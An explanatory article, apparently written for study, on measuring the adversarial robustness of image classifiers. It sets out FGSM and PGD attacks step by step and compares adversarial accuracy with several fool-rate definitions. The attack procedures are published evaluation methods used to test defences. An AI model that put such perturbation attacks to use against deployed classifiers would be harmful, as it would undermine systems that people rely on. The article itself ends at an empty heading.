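# Measuring adversarial robustness: fool rate, adversarial accuracy and attack strength on datasets with few classes

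## Classifiers, label sets and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training on labelled images sets the weights, the numbers that control these operations. Someone who knows how can make a network mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that people barely notice. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps its correct labels under such changes. Researchers usually report it as a single percentage, which was a little above 70 in 2024 for the best models on the most studied dataset.

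### From pixels to a label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue). In the usual 8-bit format, each number is an integer from 0 to 255. Most papers divide by 255, so that black is 0 and full brightness is 1, but both scales are common.

The last layer of the network produces K numbers, where K is the number of classes in the label set. These raw scores are the logits, and the classifier's label is the class with the highest logit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the step that usually follows, the softmax, which turns the logits z into K numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

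$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

People treat the softmax outputs as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so applying it does not change the predicted label. The classifier has no "none of the above" option, so it assigns one of the K labels even to a blank grey square.

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for ship. The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, which is 1.0 here. The network's label is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

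During training, the standard measure of how wrong the network is on an image is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. The cat photograph has a loss of 0.35. If small changes to the pixels moved the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and −1.0, the loss would rise to 0.84, the margin would fall to −0.2, and the predicted label would become "dog".

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a list with one entry for each pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up a little. In training, an algorithm computes a similar gradient for the weights and moves the weights so as to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the pixels so as to raise it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write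 out the pixel gradient for an image x with true class y. Grouped by wrong class k, it comes to

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left( \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y \right)$$

Following this gradient lowers the true class's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that class's current probability. For the cat photograph, the weight is 0.26 on "dog" and 0.035 on "ship", so the gradient points mostly towards "dog". An attacker can also use the margin directly, by raising the highest wrong logit relative to the true one. That objective depends on only two logits at a time, while the cross-entropy depends on all K.

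### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image altered slightly, by an optimisation procedure, so that a network mislabels it. For every network they studied and every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples that were hard to tell apart from the original by eye. In one figure, a network labels a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich". Researchers had previously tended to assume that a network that labels a photograph correctly will also be right about all nearly identical photographs.

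Their comparison with random noise shows that the effect of these changes depends on their specific pattern. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. The network still classified 51% of the images correctly, although the digits were hardly readable. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 were enough to reduce its accuracy to zero.

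*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how small changes to an image can add up to a large change in its score. The model multiplies each of the image's n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If every value moves by the same small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each move raises the score, and the total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε at 0.03 the score rises by about 92 times the average weight size, although no value has moved by more than 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so on average its effects cancel.

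Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work, with the sign of the pixel gradient in place of the sign of the weight. Their best-known picture, reprinted in *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, shows a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after each pixel is changed by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They also trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, a two-class problem where the method finds the worst possible change exactly. At a per-pixel limit of 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

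The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one and meant to make the model give the wrong output. Counting adversarial examples requires precise definitions of "small" and "wrong".

### The threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of any defence, because a claim of robustness without stated conditions is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

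The main distinction between attackers' goals is whether the attack is untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker, such as "ostrich". Carlini and Wagner report results for three choices of target: a random wrong label, the wrong label easiest to reach, and the hardest. They tried all nine wrong labels for each image when there were ten classes, and a sample of 100 when there were a thousand. In some two-class problems, the attacker wants only one kind of error. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to label a malicious program as harmless, but has no use for the reverse mistake.

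A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and so can compute the pixel gradient. A black-box attacker knows less. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, divide black-box attackers into those who see the model's output probabilities, those who see only its final label, and those who train a substitute model on similar data and hope that what fools the substitute also fools the original. Most published robustness figures assume a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this with an old rule from cryptography, that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

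A perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), usually limits how much the attacker can change the input. In most work, ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value, called an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit. In other work, it limits the total Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) or the number of pixels changed (ℓ0).

The most common per-pixel budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. The attacker can change every value in the image at once, each in whichever direction most harms the classifier's prediction.

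Every perturbation budget rests on the assumption that no change within it alters what the picture shows. For 8/255 on small photographs, this is only roughly true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that a strong attack had altered within that budget to fool their most robust model. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of such images, so a person would be marked wrong on them too. The human study was small, but if the estimate is about right, a perfect score under this threat model is neither reachable nor desirable.

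Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that per-pixel limits match few real attacks, since a real attacker has no reason to respect them. They defend using these limits on the grounds that a model that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under less restricted ones.

### The datasets

Most of the figures in this field come from six public datasets. Each has a fixed label set and a set of test images held out from training.

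| Dataset | What the images show | K | Image size | Test images | Usual per-pixel budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | 10,000 | 0.3 (about 76/255) |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | 10,000 | often 0.1 (about 26/255), less settled |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 26,032 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10,000 | 8/255 |
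| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects, scenes | 100 | 32 × 32, colour | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | objects and animals, many of them close relatives | 1,000 | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 50,000 (validation set) | 4/255 |

Researchers usually create two-class tasks by selecting two classes from a larger dataset, as with the 3s and 7s above.

The budgets differ a good deal, but not because of the number of classes. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so a person can still read them after a change that would ruin a photograph. Even there, 0.3 seems to be close to the limit. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports attempts to train a robust MNIST model at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, none of which succeeded above 0.3. At 0.5 the task becomes impossible, since the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.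 On ImageNet, by contrast, Carlini and Wagner made a network mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

Four of the six sets have ten classes, and an even larger share of the literature uses ten-class sets. A large part of the reason is that attacks on bigger images take more computation. An ImageNet image at the usual crop has 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and every step of an attack has to process all of them. Dong and colleagues tested on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet.

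Researchers also use MNIST and CIFAR-10 out of habit. The first robust models to become standard targets were for these datasets, and later authors kept using them so that their results would be comparable. In 2021, *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with downloadable models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, had 39 models under the per-pixel threat model for CIFAR-10, 14 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet. A later list by Croce and colleagues, with entries up to 2024, has 76, 38 and 30. Researchers have had little reason to abandon CIFAR-10, because nobody has solved it. Bartoldson and colleagues call it a "toy" dataset, but they still needed 300 million synthetic training images to raise the record by three points.

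### Clean accuracy, adversarial training and a figure of 70%

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model labels correctly. The RobustBench list includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that correctly labels 9,478 of the 10,000 test images, a clean accuracy of 94.78%. Its accuracy falls to 0.00% under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

The main remedy is adversarial training: attack the training images while training, and teach the model the correct labels for the attacked versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two nested parts,

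$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

where θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The inner part looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and in practice a short gradient attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on what the attack found. Random noise is no substitute. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST models on noisy images, the models still mislabelled 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, while training on adversarial examples brought the error down from 89.4% to 17.9%, against a weak one-step attack. The price is computing time, since with a ten-step attack each training step costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one. Some clean accuracy usually goes as well. Mądry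 and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks.

The best CIFAR-10 model in the later RobustBench list, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an accuracy of 73.71% under attack, both measured over all 10,000 test images. The second figure would be about 79% if measured only over the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly for an altered version to count as an adversarial example. The 73.71% also depends on the budget of 8/255 and on the attack, because a better attack might have fooled the model on more images.

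Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is an average over ten classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an adversarially trained model that correctly classified 71.9% of ship images and 21.2% of cat images under attack. A claim that a model is "70% robust" is therefore unclear unless the paper states what the percentage measures and which images it covers.

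## How a gradient attack with a fixed number of steps works

Most published robustness percentages come from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes a fixed number of steps. Each step shifts every pixel value slightly in whichever direction raises the model's loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and simpler attack, takes a single step as large as the perturbation budget allows.

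### A single step

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM along with their argument that networks are nearly linear. For an image x with true class y, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the original image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in that direction. The attack requires one gradient computation.

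The attack can ignore the sizes of the gradient's entries because a per-pixel limit applies to each value separately. Moving an unimportant pixel less would not let an important one move further, so every pixel may as well move by the full amount allowed.

A linear classifier with two classes and four pixels shows the arithmetic. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values minus 0.48. The pixels are 0.60, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.40 and the weights are 2, −1, 0.5 and −1.5, so the margin is 0.70 − 0.48 = 0.22 and the label is correct. With only one wrong class, the pixel gradient is the list of weights multiplied by a negative number, so each pixel should move against the sign of its weight. At a budget of 0.05:

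| Weight | Pixel before | Pixel after | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.100 |
| −1.0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.025 |
| −1.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.075 |

The changes add up to −0.25, the margin falls to −0.03, and the label is now wrong. Each pixel lowers the margin by ε times the absolute value of its weight, so in general

$$m(x') = m(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

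The absolute weights here add up to 5, so the smallest budget that brings the margin to zero is 0.22 / 5 = 0.044. No attack on a linear two-class model can do this with a smaller budget, because every pixel contributes as much as it can. The formula needs a correction only when a pixel reaches black or white. If the first pixel had started at 0.02, it could have fallen by only 0.02, which would have reduced the margin by 0.04 instead of 0.10.

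In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the signs computed at the original image may be wrong by the time the pixels reach the edge of the budget. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) shows this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at a budget of 2/255, the smallest tested, but accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to 32/255. A version of FGSM that took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one did better at every budget below 48/255.

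### PGD-T, line by line

That many-step version is the direct ancestor of PGD. Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point and argued for the result as the standard attack. Written PGD-T for T steps, it runs as follows, with α for the step size:

1. Start from the original image, or from a copy with a random amount between −ε and ε added to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, using the true label.
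3. Keep only the signs. Add α to each value whose sign is positive and subtract α from each value whose sign is negative.
4. Project: if a value is now more than ε away from its original, put it back at exactly ε away.
5. Clip: if a value is below 0 or above full brightness, put it back at that limit.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until T steps are complete, then stop and check the label of the final image.

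Under a per-pixel limit, lines 4 and 5 treat each value separately, and Kurakin and colleagues write them as a single formula. On the 0 to 255 scale, for an original value X and a proposed value X′, the result is

$$\min\{255,\; X + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X - \varepsilon,\; X'\}\}$$

In the earlier example, a value of 120 with a budget of 8 can range from 112 to 128. With a step of 2 and a random start at 125, a positive gradient moves the value to 127 and then to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. The value stays there as long as the gradient is positive. If the gradient at 128 turns negative, the value drops to 126, and if the gradient then turns positive again, it returns to 128.

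FGSM is PGD with one step, α equal to ε and no random start. The name "PGD-20" gives the number of steps but not the step size, the starting point, the number of attempts per image or the rule for deciding which of the 20 images counts, and all four can change the score.

### Reach: whether the attack can spend its budget

Each step moves a pixel value by at most α, so T steps move it by at most α × T, the attack's reach. If the reach is smaller than the budget ε, an attack that starts from the original image cannot use the whole budget.

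Four steps of 1/255 can change each pixel by at most 4/255, so the attack uses only half of a reported budget of 8/255. In the four-pixel example, four steps of 0.01 reduce the margin by only 0.20, to 0.02, so the image counts as robust. A fifth step would cause a misclassification, as would FGSM.

A random start does not fix this. If each pixel starts at a random point in the allowed range and then moves 4/255 in the right direction, it ends up on average 3.5/255 from its original value in that direction. This is slightly less than the 4/255 it would reach by starting at its original value, because about half of the pixels start on the wrong side. An attack needs a reach of twice the budget to be sure of crossing the whole range from any starting point.

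In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network on two-class security data, such as network traffic labelled normal or hostile, with budgets up to 0.30 (in standard deviations of each feature). Their PGD attack took 10 steps of 0.01 and was weaker than FGSM, which reviewers found odd. Carlini and colleagues had listed this comparison as a sanity test, because a many-step attack that does worse than a single-step one is probably faulty.

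Rajhans and Khawarev then varied the step size and measured accuracy averaged over all the budgets, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. On the network-traffic data, the average was 0.713 under FGSM. Under ten PGD steps it was 0.761 with a step size of 0.01, 0.724 with 0.02 and 0.679 with 0.05. They argue that the projection keeps cutting back the small steps when the budget is small, but their argument treats 10 × 0.01 as 0.30 instead of 0.10. A simpler explanation is the attack's reach. Ten steps of 0.01 cannot use the full budget when it is above 0.10, and ten steps of 0.02 cannot when it is above 0.20, while ten steps of 0.05 can cover all the budgets. They recommend a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, which gives a reach of exactly ε and is therefore enough only if no pixel ever has to reverse direction.

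Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-ran the original test of a published defence, a group of networks trained to differ from one another. The test used 10 steps of 0.003, so it could change each pixel by at most 0.030 of the 0.031 allowed. The defence's accuracy under attack was 48% with those 10 steps and 0% with 100. The missing 0.001 cannot explain all of that drop, so most of it must come from pixels that needed to change direction on the way, or from images that needed more than ten gradient computations.

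Typical settings allow more total movement than this, by varying amounts. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used 10 steps of 2/255 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The appendix to the benchmark by Dong and colleagues lists 20 steps of 0.15ε for most white-box experiments.

| Evaluation | Budget | Step | T | Reach | Reach ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
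| Rajhans and Khawarev, largest budget | 0.30 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Defence re-run by Pintor and colleagues | 0.031 | 0.003 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.97 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 20/255 | 1.25 |
| Li and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 20/255 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| Dong and colleagues | ε | 0.15ε | 20 | 3ε | 3 |
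| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 40/255 | 5 |

### Which image counts

PGD-20 produces 20 altered images, all within the budget. Any image that the model mislabels is an adversarial example, but the usual procedure, which Li and colleagues spell out, scores only the last one.

The last image is usually the most damaging, since each step tries to raise the loss, but an attack can push an image over the decision boundary at step 12 and back again at step 15. Pintor and colleagues found that four widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded. When they re-ran attacks on two published defences, this hid successes on 23% of the images for one and 33% for the other. Both defences give the attacker very noisy gradients, one by transforming the input at random and the other by switching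 off all but the largest outputs in each layer, so an image can easily switch between the right and wrong labels during the attack. Pintor and colleagues found no such cases for an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. The choice of which image to return therefore matters most for unusual defences, whose claims also most need checking.

The remedy is to check the predicted label after every step and count the image as broken if any step succeeds. The attack can then stop at the first success without changing the score. However, stopping early produces an image that the model only just mislabels, while a full run keeps raising the loss. An attacker who wants to use the image against a different model would prefer the full run.

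Random starts raise a similar question. Because PGD follows the local gradient, runs from different starting points can end in different places, and an image that survives one run may fall in another. Evaluators therefore often run the attack several times per image and count the image as broken if any run breaks it. On the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, these choices gave the following accuracies at a budget of 0.3:

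| Attack | Runs per image | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD-40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD-100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD-40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD-100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Twenty runs of PGD-40 reduced accuracy more than a single 100-step run did, but took eight times as many gradient computations.

The measured success rate depends on how the evaluator combines the runs. Suppose an attack succeeds on an image in one run out of three. This counts as one third of a success if the runs are averaged, but as a full success under the any-run rule. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study of a variant component for vision models, first reported attack success as an average over several runs. When the attacks were repeated with three random starts per image, success rates rose on all four datasets, but the ranking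 of the models stayed the same.

In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pool runs with different step sizes. For each original image, they collect only the final image from each of five runs with a step of ε/4 and five with a step of ε/10, add the single-step result, and keep whichever of the eleven lowers the margin most.

### Images that fall quickly and images that go round in circles

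If an evaluator runs 1,000 steps on every image, most of the computation goes to images on which the attack never succeeds. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that the attack often repeats itself during those steps.

Each step of PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the current image, so if the image returns to an earlier position, the attack repeats the same steps forever. Every position in the loop has already failed to fool the model, so further steps cannot succeed. Loops are more likely than they may seem, because with a step of ε/4 and a start at the original image, each pixel value has only nine possible positions, and after a few steps a typical value stays at one edge of its range. The simplest loop has two positions. The loss would be highest somewhere outside the allowed range, and a few pixels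 step back and forth along its edge, like the value that alternated between 126 and 128 above. Doldo and colleagues also saw longer loops, more often on the small CIFAR images than on ImageNet.

The algorithm is ordinary PGD with two extra checks. It starts with a perturbation of zero and an empty list. At each step it computes the gradient, takes a signed step and projects. If the model gives a wrong label, the algorithm stops and reports a success. If the new perturbation is already on the list, it stops and reports a failure. Otherwise it adds the perturbation to the list and continues, up to the maximum number of steps. In practice the list holds a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation to save memory.

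Doldo and colleagues ran this on twelve robust models from RobustBench with a step of ε/4 and at most 1,000 steps. They used the usual budget for each dataset. On every model the algorithm gave exactly the same adversarial accuracy as 1,000 ordinary steps. Six of the twelve show the range of results:

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy after attack | Median steps, fallen images | Median steps, surviving images | Steps saved overall |
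|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 3 | 82 | 90.8% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 3 | 578 | 41.7% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 3 | 34 | 96.2% |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 2 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 40.22% | 3 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 3 | 442 | 45.8% |

On eleven of the twelve models, the median successful attack took three steps, and on the twelfth it took two. Three steps of ε/4 change a pixel by at most three quarters of the budget, so at least half of the successful attacks would also have worked with a smaller budget. A few took much longer, and the mean over all successful attacks was between 3 and 8 steps.

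The surviving images differ far more between models. On WRN-70-16, half of them entered a loop within 34 steps, so a longer run could not break them. On the two "Improving" models, which come from the same paper, most surviving images showed no loop in 1,000 steps, so checking for loops saved almost no computation. The later steps still had little effect on these two models. The models scored 45.02% and 40.30% in a separate run limited to 500 steps, and 44.93% and 40.22% with 1,000, a difference of about nine and eight images out of 10,000.

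Once this attack enters a loop, it will never fool the model on this image from the same start with the same step size, but a different start, step size or attack still might. Doldo and colleagues tried jumping to a new random start whenever a loop appeared, within a total of 500 steps. That lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 0.34 points on five of the seven CIFAR models, and left it at most a few hundredths of a point higher on the other two. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, found more failures, with a gap of up to 7 points on CIFAR-100.

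The quick falls may also be specific to adversarially trained models under per-pixel budgets. Huang and colleagues tested ordinary pretrained networks under a small limit on the Euclidean length of the change. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct labels after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, so about half of the images it had labelled correctly fell after the tenth step. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 points over the same range.

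### Steps to failure on Fashion-MNIST

Doldo and colleagues saved computing time by using the number of attack steps before the model mislabels an image. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asks whether this number can also help measure robustness. Steps-to-failure, the first step at which the model's label is wrong, differs from image to image, whereas adversarial accuracy records only whether the attack succeeded on each image.

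Durgule trained three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, one on ordinary images and two adversarially, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The attack was PGD-20 with a step size of ε/4, so its 20 steps add up to five times the budget ε. To measure accuracy, Durgule attacked all 10,000 test images with three random starts each and counted an image as broken if any run broke it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
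|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded every step of the attack on 3,000 images per model, using a single random start and only images that the model initially labelled correctly. The average loss rose quickly on the ordinary model. On the two adversarially trained models it rose slowly and almost in parallel, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Because their adversarial accuracies were much further apart, at 8.35% and 68.24%, Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a model is. Steps-to-failure separated the models clearly. The ordinary model failed at the first step, the model trained at 0.1 failed at scattered times, and many images lasted to the end on the model trained at 0.2.

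The comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves Durgule presents are for 0.1, while the accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% are for 0.2. At 0.1 the two models score 72.98% and 75.26%, a difference of 2.3 points, so one would expect similar loss curves. To show that loss curves mislead, Durgule would need the curves at 0.2, where the models differ much more. Durgule recorded these but presents only the results for 0.1.

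The same problem weakens the case for steps-to-failure, which Durgule also plotted at 0.1. About 85% of the images that the model trained at 0.1 had labelled correctly before the attack survived three runs, compared with about 89% for the model trained at 0.2. Most images therefore last all 20 steps on both models, so the two distributions can differ only modestly. The ordinary model differs clearly from the other two, but adversarial accuracy already shows that.

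Steps-to-failure also depends on the attack's settings. If the attack moves an image in a straight line until the model misclassifies it, halving the step size would roughly double the count for the same model. Counts from two papers are therefore comparable only if the step size, the budget and the starting point match.

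## Adversarial accuracy and fool rate: what each counts

After an attack, each test image has three labels: the true label, the model's prediction before the attack and its prediction afterwards. Adversarial accuracy and the various fool rates are all fractions computed from these labels. They differ in which images they count and which total they divide by, and papers often use the same name for different fractions.

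### Four groups of images

A model labels each image correctly or wrongly before the attack, and correctly or wrongly after it. The table below sorts 1,000 test images from an invented example into these four groups.

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | A = 480 | B = 320 | 800 |
| Wrong before the attack | C = 10 | D = 190 | 200 |
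| Total | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |

On 70 of the 190 images in D, the model gave the same wrong label both times, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat. On the other 120, it switched from one wrong label to another, such as from "dog" to "ship". Let S be the set of these 120 images. With two classes, S is always empty because each image has only one possible wrong label.

With N for the total number of images, the three scores are:

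$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \frac{A + C}{N} = \frac{490}{1000} = 49\%$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{B + C + S}{N} = \frac{450}{1000} = 45\%$$

$$\text{correct-only fool rate} = \frac{B}{A + B} = \frac{320}{800} = 40\%$$

All three percentages describe the same attack on the same model. The 120 images in S don't affect adversarial accuracy, since the model was wrong about them anyway, but the flip rate counts each one as a successful attack. The flip rate also counts the 10 images in C, where the attack corrected a mistake. The correct-only fool rate leaves out both groups and divides by 800 instead of 1,000.

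### Converting one score into the other

Many papers publish only one of these scores, so readers often need to convert. This is easy if every image that was wrong at the start counts as wrong throughout, which means that C is zero. Adversarial accuracy is then A/N, which splits into two factors:

$$\frac{A}{N} = \frac{A + B}{N} \times \frac{A}{A + B} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{correct-only fool rate})$$

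In the example, this gives 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%, one percentage point below the measured 49%, because the measured figure includes the 10 images in C.

It makes sense to count those 10 images as wrong, because the model already mislabels them and an attacker can leave them unchanged, which is within any perturbation budget. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on robust models, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the model labels correctly under every permitted change, so an image that starts out mislabelled counts as wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They attack only the images that the model labelled correctly, so the conversion holds exactly.

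If the evaluator attacks every image and scores whatever comes out, the exact relation has an extra term:

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{correct-only fool rate}) + \frac{C}{N}$$

Estimating the fool rate from the two accuracies alone, as 1 minus their ratio, gives a result that is too low by C/(A + B). In the example, the estimate is 38.75% and the true rate is 40%.

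Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They needed the estimate because they lacked the original images for some attacks. To check it, they tested 36 ImageNet models on 19 attacks for which they had the originals, and compared the estimate with the true rate for all 684 pairs of model and attack. The estimate was too low by 3.09 points on average (standard deviation 1.93), because some images went from wrong to right. For a model with 80% clean accuracy, a gap of that size would mean that about 25 images in every 1,000 had moved into group C, or one in eight of the model's original mistakes. The estimate still ranked the models consistently.

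Their attacks did not use gradients and included changes such as geometric patterns laid over the image, which can shift the prediction toward any label. PGD pushes an image away from its true label, so it should rarely correct a mistake. The error for PGD is therefore probably smaller than 3 points, although an attack that pushes an image away from the model's own prediction could still correct some mistakes by accident.

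When the model is fixed, clean accuracy is fixed too, so the attack that leaves the lowest adversarial accuracy also has the highest correct-only fool rate (again if C is zero). Both scores therefore rank attacks on the same model in the same order. They may rank different models in different orders, because the models' clean accuracies differ.

### Crediting the attack with the model's own errors

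A common shortcut is to subtract adversarial accuracy from 100 and call the result the attack success rate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, define the success rate of an untargeted attack in this way, as the share of all images whose label after the attack differs from the true one:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\left[F(x^{\text{adv}}) \neq y\right]$$

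Here 𝒟 is the test set, F is the model under attack, and 𝕀 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In terms of the table, this is (B + D)/N, or 51% in the example. Of those 51 points, 19 come from images the model had already mislabelled. An attack that changed no images would score 20%.

The effect is large on difficult datasets. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, mislabels 42.6% of unaltered validation images. An attack that left every image unchanged would therefore have a 42.6% success rate against CaffeNet by this formula.

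The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show the same thing on a robust model. The last column of this table uses the conversion, assuming C is zero.

| Attack on the adversarially trained model | Adversarial accuracy | 100 minus adversarial accuracy | Correct-only fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |
| FGSM, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 85.6% | 14.4% | 1.9% |
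| FGSM, computed on the model itself | 56.1% | 43.9% | 35.7% |
| PGD-20, computed on the model itself | 45.8% | 54.2% | 47.5% |

The attack in the second row lowers accuracy by only 1.7 points, but the shortcut gives it a success rate of 14.4%, nearly all of which is the model's ordinary error. For the strongest attack the two figures are closer, at 54.2% and 47.5%. The distortion is worst for weak attacks because the model's own errors make up most of their score.

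Wang and colleagues run their attacks only on images that every system in the comparison labels correctly, so that existing errors don't count as successes. On such a subset the "wrong before" row of the table is empty, and 100 minus adversarial accuracy, the flip rate and the correct-only fool rate all equal B/N. To tell whether a published success rate includes the model's own errors, a reader therefore needs to know both the formula and which images it was applied to.

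### Where the terms came from

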